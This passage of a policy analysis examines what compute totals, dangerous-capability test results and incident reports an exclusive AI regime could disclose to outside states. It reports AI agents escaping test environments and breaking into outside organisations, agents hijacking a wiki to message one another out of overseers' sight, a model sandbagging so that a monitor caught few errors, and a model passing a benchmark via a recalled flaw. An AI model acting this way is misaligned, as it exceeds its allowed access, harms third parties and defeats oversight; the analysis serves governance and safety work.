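Companies also disclose a lot about their computing power when they want investors. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. SpaceX gave processor counts and power figures for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis in a filing before it sold shares, and Epoch's *Colossus 2* uses them alongside satellite and drone images. Members would struggle to justify withholding information from an excluded government if a company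 has already given it to potential shareholders.

### One site and the proposed treaty limits

Colossus 2 is the largest site in the hub, with an estimated 1.475 million H100e. Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the site achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, the site performs:

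1.475 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about 75 times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4. The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch defines the H100e by its 8-bit speed, which is nearly twice as high and would give a result of 3 × 10²⁷.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set numerical limits. The four are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table gives their limits on a single training run. The last two columns use the assumptions of the calculation above.

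| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Time for Colossus 2 to reach the ban | H100s needed to reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 28 minutes | 965 |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | none given | 10²⁵ | 4.7 hours | 9,650 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 20 days | 965,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 20 days | 965,000 |

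*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also cap the speed of a computing system, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second respectively. Colossus 2, at about 1.5 × 10²¹, exceeds those limits roughly 150-fold and 15-fold if its chips count as one system. An outsider can check a speed limit much more easily than the limits on training runs, because it depends on what the site could do rather than on what its owner actually did.

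### What the chips were used for

In those 30 days, the owner of Colossus 2 could do one training run that exceeds every limit in the table, do 150 runs of 10²⁵ operations each, or train nothing and answer customers' questions all month. A satellite photograph would look much the same in each case. Power readings would help a little, but most sites draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average anyway, because of idle time and maintenance.

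Outsiders may not know who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at a neighbouring site and Anthropic as their only user, under an agreement signed in May 2026. The two companies made the agreement public, but Epoch notes that such deals are often secret.

National totals are harder still to interpret. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest was used for commercial work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements social media users see. A country with a large stock of chips may therefore have a small frontier programme. An excluded state would need evidence from inside the sites, through inspectors or technical verification, to find out what the chips were used for.

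Compute totals are nearly useless for self-protection. A hospital's engineers can't use them to repair software, and a government gets at most early warning that somebody will soon be able to train a larger model.

They are more useful for checking commitments, because a site can't do more computing than its capacity allows. Members could declare how many operations they used for training, experiments and running models, and how much capacity sat idle. Outsiders could then check whether the total matched their estimate of capacity. This would expose a very large undeclared run but could easily miss a small one. If outsiders underestimated the capacity of a site the size of Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.4, about 6 × 10²⁶ operations a month would be unaccounted for, enough for 60 runs at the 10²⁵ limit.

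Totals also help in judging whether exclusion is still justified, because they show whether outsiders are catching up in hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 5.5% of the latest figure for Colossus 2. But a gap in chips does not establish that the members' models are dangerous, or that their safeguards are better than anyone else's.

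### Better algorithms and hidden chips

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve. If a new method cuts the compute a dangerous capability requires by a factor of ten, a run of 10²⁴ operations can do what used to take 10²⁵, while the declared totals stay the same. Members would have to keep lowering their limits to contain the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the limits fall, they approach the compute available at sites too small for anyone to find.

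They judge that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site at the detection limit can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴, which a tenth as many chips could reach in the same time, so satellites alone could not enforce it.

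Sales records cover some of what satellites miss. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Nobody is likely to have gathered all of these in one secret place, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Under the assumptions above, a site with 100,000 H100e would pass 10²⁵ operations in three days but need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷. New methods of training across distant sites could let an owner combine several small ones, and the largest single site would then no longer be a good guide to the largest possible training run.

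### Whether site data help an attacker

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), but that secrecy did not protect these three. Chan also quotes an IT specialist who calls such facilities hard to hide. A month later, an Iranian commander threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi in a video that cut from a blurred satellite map to sharp night-vision footage of the campus (The Next Web, 2026).

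For a large site, then, publishing the location and approximate capacity tells an attacker little new. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the sites it hit. A public list of what each site was used for would have shown Iran which targets mattered most. This is a problem for a transparency scheme, because an excluded state that wants to check commitments also wants to know what each site does.

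Members could publish capacity for each large site but report its uses only as national totals. They could also leave out the addresses of sites below about 10 megawatts, which an attacker might not find otherwise. However, keeping the uses secret is only a partial defence. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it attacked data centres partly to find out what role they played in supporting enemy forces.

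### The plutonium declarations

States in another exclusive regime have published totals of this kind for more than 25 years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and in December 1997 all five joined Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland in adopting guidelines for managing civil plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated the guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (INFCIRC/549, 1998). According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the nine states agreed to publish annual figures for their plutonium holdings, annual estimates of the plutonium in their spent civil reactor fuel, and occasional statements of strategy.

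The annual form gives national totals in tonnes, divided by where the material is, such as reprocessing plants or fuel factories. The latest figures, for the end of 2024, total about 379 tonnes, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Britain owned 116.8 tonnes, France 99.25, Russia 66.1, the United States 49.4 and Japan 44.4. Some entries are vague. Belgium, for example, reported "not zero, but less than 50 kg" in certain categories, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms.

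The declarations leave out military stocks. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that about another 140 tonnes are in weapons or available for them, including about 88 in Russia. China and Russia said from the start that they would report surplus military plutonium only after moving it to peaceful use. Even for the declared material, outsiders mostly rely on promises, because international safeguards cover only 146 of the 379 tonnes. A compute declaration limited to civil data centres would likewise leave out military ones, and a member could move its most sensitive work there.

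Participation has also been uneven. The first American declaration, for the end of 1997, did not arrive until September 1999. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that neither Britain nor the United States had submitted figures for 2023 by March 2025. Britain's arrived later, while the United States skipped that year and included some of the figures in its next report. China last reported for the end of 2016, when it had 40.9 kg of plutonium. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, finds that China has since begun operating a new reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Regular steam from a nearby boiler house suggests the plant is running, but photographs cannot show how much plutonium it separates.

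Compute declarations would be easier to check in this respect, because a data centre's cooling equipment indicates its capacity. But they would go out of date much sooner. The declared plutonium total grew by little more than 1% in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it more than triples in a year, and a report as late as the first American one would understate it by a factor of nearly eight. Members would need to report at least every quarter.

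Regular reporting also makes it easy to notice when a state refuses to report. China gave no clear reason when it stopped reporting under the plutonium guidelines, and Japan has used meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to press it to resume. Japan can't do more than ask because the guidelines are voluntary. Under an agreement like Belfield's, a state that stopped reporting could lose its access to chips.

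## Disclosing the results of dangerous-capability tests

Developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can escape human control or help someone do serious harm, such as making a virus. Knowing a country's compute is not enough to tell, because it indicates only roughly how large a model the country could train. The members' case for excluding other states rests largely on the test results. Members can usually publish a test's conclusion safely, but publishing the details an outsider would need to check it is riskier, because some of them would also help a reader acquire the capability.

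### How an evaluation runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released on 3 September 2026, contains a typical biological test. OpenAI was worried about a novice who wants to make a known biological threat and gets stuck in the laboratory. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied the 322 virology questions. Each describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

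Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They vary the instructions, give the model tools, and sometimes use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Without elicitation, a low score may only reflect poor testing. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio had given the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. To interpret Astra's score, OpenAI set a threshold of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

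The last step is a judgement based on several tests. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI classed it as "High" in biology, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI called this a precaution because two of the three tests may have become too easy to be informative and further laboratory trials could change the conclusion.

### Six layers of a result

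An evaluation produces at least six kinds of information, and members could disclose some without the others. Weapons builders who have access to a model and want its help might use this information, as might those who want to train a model with the same capability.

| Layer | Use to a defender | Use to a weapons builder |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Shows that the developer looked for the danger | Almost none |
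| Whether the model crossed a threshold | A reason to prepare, and the field to prepare in | Proof that the capability exists, valuable mainly the first time |
| The score | Shows trends and the distance from human experts | Shows which model is worth stealing or misusing |
| The tasks | Show whether the test measures the real danger | A target to train a model on, and sometimes hints about weapons |
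| The method | Shows whether the score is too low, and lets others repeat the test | Techniques for getting more out of a model |
| The transcripts | Reveal the exact flaws to repair | Working answers |

The first three layers usually carry little risk. Participants in a workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar split, with general findings going to a wide audience and detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies.

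Transcripts are the hardest results to assign to recipients, because their value to a defender depends on the field. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may give a software vendor what it needs to write a patch, so members should send it to the vendor and nobody else. For a transcript that explains how to grow a pathogen, no vendor can issue a comparable fix. Only a small group of biological defenders could use it, such as the companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

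### What OpenAI published about Astra

Another of Astra's biological tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on knowledge that people normally get only from practice. OpenAI published the number and format of the questions, the experts' score of 80%, and Astra's score, but not the questions themselves. It says this keeps the test accurate, because a model can't have learned the answers to questions that have never been public. It doesn't mention the danger of publishing them, although a list of the points where weapons makers get stuck seems clearly worth withholding.

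SecureBio also tested Astra independently, and one of its results is more clearly hazardous. In a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past order screening, the helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. The card reports this result and SecureBio's doubts about whether the strategy would work in practice, but omits the strategy itself. Governments can therefore learn from the card that DNA screening needs attention, without would-be attackers learning more than that some way around it may exist.

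Law also limits what biological testers can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They therefore often test models on harmless tasks that require similar skills. OpenAI, for example, asked Astra to predict how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses would let a virus enter cells, using laboratory data from viruses that could not reproduce. Astra's best score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75 that OpenAI had set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing a threshold was difficult, and outsiders can't easily tell whether 0.75 is the right one.

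The main public cyber test in the card, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns partial credit for any of 16 steps along the way and full credit if one of its five attempts lets it run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort.

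OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated. On one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw from its training, and broke in with that. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

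OpenAI disclosed the existence of those two flaws but not their details, which it was passing to the software's maintainers. *Path to Astra* (2026) also omits details of tests that OpenAI's experts ran by hand. Astra broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single web file, and it took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account, but OpenAI doesn't name either product. On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to meet the definition of that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition contains no number, so OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many".

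### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris, governments and AI companies promised to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also promised a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and results. They said the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could help make results comparable.

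The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as state signatories. The Dutch copy, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both copies list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and the Canadian copy also lists Sakana AI and four civil society groups.

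Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. If Washington ordered a test result classified, that order would presumably override any promise OpenAI or Anthropic had made in Paris. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

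The signatories don't define "sensitive" or name anyone to decide what it covers, so it could apply to commercial secrets and embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. The definition matters more because the repository might include protocols and tools, which belong to the layers that help a weapons builder most. The signatories also don't set a deadline for publishing or specify whether the promise covers models that a company uses only internally.

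If developers decide for themselves what to disclose, the promise adds little to existing practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on sharing its results, because the developer chose what to tell governments and did not commit to publishing reports. National authorities could decide instead, but member governments have their own reasons for secrecy.

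*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third option. Independent evaluators would write the report, and the developer could remove passages only on narrow, agreed grounds. It could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the missing passages affected the conclusions. This is better for outsiders, though it depends on the agreed grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar list of grounds that includes commercially sensitive information. An excluded state should object to that item, since it would let a company withhold findings unrelated to proliferation.

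### Why a score needs its method

Astra's score on the 60-question test depends heavily on how testers count refusals. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%. OpenAI also published a figure of 90%, or 54 questions, which counts 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. SecureBio leaves refusals out of the total, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The expert threshold is 80%, so the same answers fall below it under the first method and above it under the other two. A government told only that Astra scored 63%, below the expert threshold, would draw the wrong conclusion.

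Standard summaries are the usual answer to this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. A report should give the number of questions, the model version, the safeguards that were active, how human experts performed, and the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability. Ideally, the developer sets these thresholds before running the test. The report should also include a sample question, with dangerous parts redacted if necessary.

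McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave hazardous details out of a report if they show the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about them. But a report can meet all their criteria and still describe a bad test, because the criteria cover only how clearly a developer reports its work.

Even an honest and complete report can understate a capability if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted, but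 OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was sandbagging. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one, because hiding a skill is easier for a model than faking a working attack.

Publishing a test's tasks would let outsiders judge the test for themselves, but it can also make later results unreliable. Later models may learn the answers in training, as Astra had apparently learned some of the flaws behind ExploitBench, and then score higher without being more skilled. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail the published tasks while leaving the capability intact. Keeping the tasks private avoids both problems, but outsiders must then trust whoever wrote them.

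Developers can publish a good deal about a test without publishing its questions. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical details, plans to release its scoring rules, analysis code, overall results and descriptions of its 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the hazardous parts. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the design, but an independent expert would have to read the hidden questions to judge whether they were any good.

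### Unreported results and unreleased models

A developer that runs many tests can mislead readers by publishing only the reassuring results, even if those results are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some reports give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. They compare the risk to the case of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

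It also matters which version's results a developer publishes. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, when dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described the British government's tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. A developer with both versions could have published only the earlier result and still been accurate.

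One partial remedy is a list of every test a developer ran, including those whose results it withholds. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has fields for unreported tests on earlier versions and for the legal or strategic reasons for omitting them. With such a list, an excluded state would at least know how many results were missing and could ask about them. A developer could still cheat by leaving a test off the list, so somebody independent needs access to its records.

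Disclosure is harder to secure for models that are never released, because developers normally publish test results at release. Under an exclusive regime, this custom would leave out the models that outsiders most need to know about. MAGIC, for example, would keep its strongest systems in a closed facility, and members of a looser regime might reserve theirs for government use. Public reports would then describe only the models that members considered safe enough to sell.

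Charnock and colleagues recommend placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly an employee's access, and having them publish detailed reports at least every quarter, whether or not the company has released anything. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the first attempt in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident.

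These early visits gave outsiders limited assurance. At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't query the model, and the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that a visit took place. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part. It would suit a trial, but in a permanent regime the companies with the worst findings would have the strongest reason to use it.

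Excluded states also start with less information. Several developers already give national AI safety institutes many details of their tests, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A government without such an institute, or without a relationship to the developers, has to rely on what the developers publish.

### Whether a bare finding helps a state prepare

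On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published something close to a bare threshold finding. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The paper gave no scores and described no tasks, but it included the definition of the level and some of the precautions OpenAI was taking.

The notice came 27 days before the release. In that time a government could ask agencies to install updates faster, put more staff on call and request access to the model for its own defenders, but it could not tell which products were at risk. It also had some months before anyone could download a similar model. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that freely available models trailed the frontier by six to ten months. The gap has narrowed since, and AISI cautions that its figures don't predict how soon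 such models will match the latest advances.

Whether a government can act on a finding depends partly on what action would cost. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that an attacker with such a tool will do $2 billion of damage, and preparation would halve the damage. Preparation is then worth $50 million. If strengthening every public system costs $80 million, acting on the finding alone would cost more than it saves, so the finding only causes alarm. If the government also knows that the model is strongest against browsers and operating systems, and protecting those costs $15 million, it should protect them. OpenAI published this kind of detail on 1 September. Naming these broad classes of software told attackers very little, since attackers already target them.

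In biology, the usefulness of a notice depends more on how the developer defines the threshold. OpenAI's High level covers helping novices create known threats, so a health ministry can stock treatments for those diseases and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Its Critical level includes helping experts develop a new kind of threat. A government told only that a model had reached that level would also need a confidential briefing, because it would not know which disease to prepare for, and broad measures such as faster vaccine production take years.

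A notice also has to stay credible. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard, and governments will stop reacting if most such warnings prove unfounded and nobody withdraws them. OpenAI confirmed its warning after 25 days. Members could commit to confirming each warning within a fixed period or announcing that further tests had cleared the model.

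## Reporting safety incidents and their fixes

Unlike a test result, an incident report describes something a model has already done. Excluded states have their strongest claim to information about incidents, because the damage may be on their own territory. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. An incident that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss. A fault that has not yet reached the outside world, such as a gap in a test network's defences, is only a hazard.

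### The parts of a report

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and breaks into a hospital network in another. A full report would have five parts, and the second country's government would need some of them sooner than others.

| Part of the report | When the affected state needs it | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and whether it is over | Within hours | Very little, unless it is the first proof that a model can do this |
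| Who suffered harm | Within hours, for its own people and organisations | Which organisations have weak defences |
| The cause, such as a badly configured test network | Within weeks, to judge whether it will happen again | Which developers have poor security and would be easier to rob |
| The technique the agent used | Within hours, but only the traces it left | A working method of attack |
| The fix | As soon as it exists | Where the flaw was, if the fix is a software patch |

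Most of the danger comes from the technique used in the break-in, and the hospital needs very little of it. Other hospitals need to know whether the agent reached them too, which they can check by searching their records for its traces, such as the internet addresses it connected from. These traces identify the intruder but don't show how to repeat the break-in. As with the transcripts of cyber tests, only the maker of the flawed software needs the technique itself.

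Sharing a patch is risky because it helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. OpenAI's Astra had access to patches when it scored 100% on ExploitBench, and anyone with a similar model could use a new patch to attack organisations that have not yet installed it. An excluded state that received patches later than everyone else would therefore be worse off than if nobody had published them.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

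On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) published a notice saying that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some safeguards reduced, and the models had left the test environment. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion by the time the team contacted it.

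OpenAI gave different people different parts of the report. It sent the technical details to the maker of a flawed program that the models had exploited. It helped Hugging Face with its investigation and began notifying other services where its models had used accounts without permission. It gave the public a general account, with updates on 28 and 29 July. Fortune (2026) noted that details were emerging piecemeal and that another company, Modal Labs, had also reported access by OpenAI's agent. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings.

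The notice prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July the company told Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments, and tried to tell the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

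In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic alerted the public registry that carried the code, but did not say in its account whether anyone had traced the owners of all 15. The company did not name the three organisations, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of one case and withheld those of the others to protect the organisations. This division is reasonable, since attackers would have learned from a name where to try next.

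On 5 August AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in tests that involved real external systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The same day OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers had found some 18,000 posts there. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

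By October governments had lost some patience. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database, Singapore and other countries asked the main AI companies for full and immediate transparency (Chee, 2026, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*). They put the request to OpenAI and Anthropic at a closed meeting (Ng, 2026, *Singapore International Cyber Week*). Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, 2026, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*), but that does not commit them to a deadline.

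### What the European Commission asked

The Commission was better informed than most governments. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the July incidents before going public. The EU's AI Act is probably part of the reason, because it lets the Commission investigate and fine developers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

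*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world in late August. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

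*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. That information is the second part of an incident report, and an affected state needs it within hours. The Commission asked for it in October, about three months after the first disclosure, and was still assessing the replies in early December. A small excluded state that cannot fine anyone would be unlikely to do better.

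The law itself has gaps. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the takeover of the wiki, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when.

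The Act also exempts research, and its reporting duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype it never meant to release. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require developers to report only a short list of severe events, and only if they happen outside structured testing. To close these gaps, a reporting duty would have to depend on what a model did and whom it affected, whether or not it was on the market.

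### Three designs for a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They describe any such system by seven choices: its goal, who reports and to whom, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report.

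The goal of a reporting system shapes most of the other choices in its design. A system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but one system rarely does both well, because companies won't volunteer their errors to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need several systems. In the industries they studied, regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while agencies without the power to punish tend to handle voluntary ones. Their framework is for use within the United States, so an excluded state would see only what the receiving agency chose to share.

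Developers already share safety information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the industry group's members signed in March 2025. Under it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell one another about model flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum is exploring how to share with governments too, but for now excluded states receive none of this information.

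The July incidents suggest that the private channel is not enough even for its members. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure led it to review its tests. Within three days of that disclosure, Anthropic had found break-ins that the victims it later reached had not noticed.

Singapore's proposal relies on reports from users of AI. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, warned that countries may come to rely on systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users would report serious failures and near misses across borders. Participants would first agree on incident categories and which details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, according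 to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong said the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

| Design | Who reports | To whom | How it protects confidences | What an excluded state would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Companies, employees, users, victims | A regulator, or an agency that cannot punish | Reports may be open, confidential or anonymous | Whatever the recipient shares |
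| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | One another | Limits on how recipients use the information | Nothing |
| Singapore's pilot | Governments, businesses and other users | Participating countries | Secure exchange, details undecided | Other participants' reports, if it joins |

Only Singapore's design gives an excluded state something to trade. A bank in Nairobi or a hospital in Dhaka may see a model fail in ways that its developer has missed, and their governments could exchange those reports for others. But users see only the effects of a failure. They could not have reported an escape from a laboratory if it did not affect them, and they may not know which model was behind an attack on them. The pilot would therefore have to supplement reports from developers. It is still a proposal. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong proposed it, promised talks among experts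 but gave no timetable.

Any government can already consult public databases of AI incidents. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, has an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Wei and Heim consider independent databases a good first step but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

### Whether reporting discourages candour

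The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if what they tell one another can trigger a legal duty to report. It wants reporting to be compulsory only for events above a clear threshold, with most near misses left to voluntary channels. The Forum's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold. But Wei and Heim, who have no such interest, similarly conclude from other industries' experience that punishment discourages candour.

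The problem is worse when a rival government is among the readers. OpenAI's notice revealed that the company had a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which any competitor would like to know. A developer that expected Chinese officials to read its reports might describe each event as vaguely as the rules allowed, or avoid investigating near misses so that it had nothing to report.

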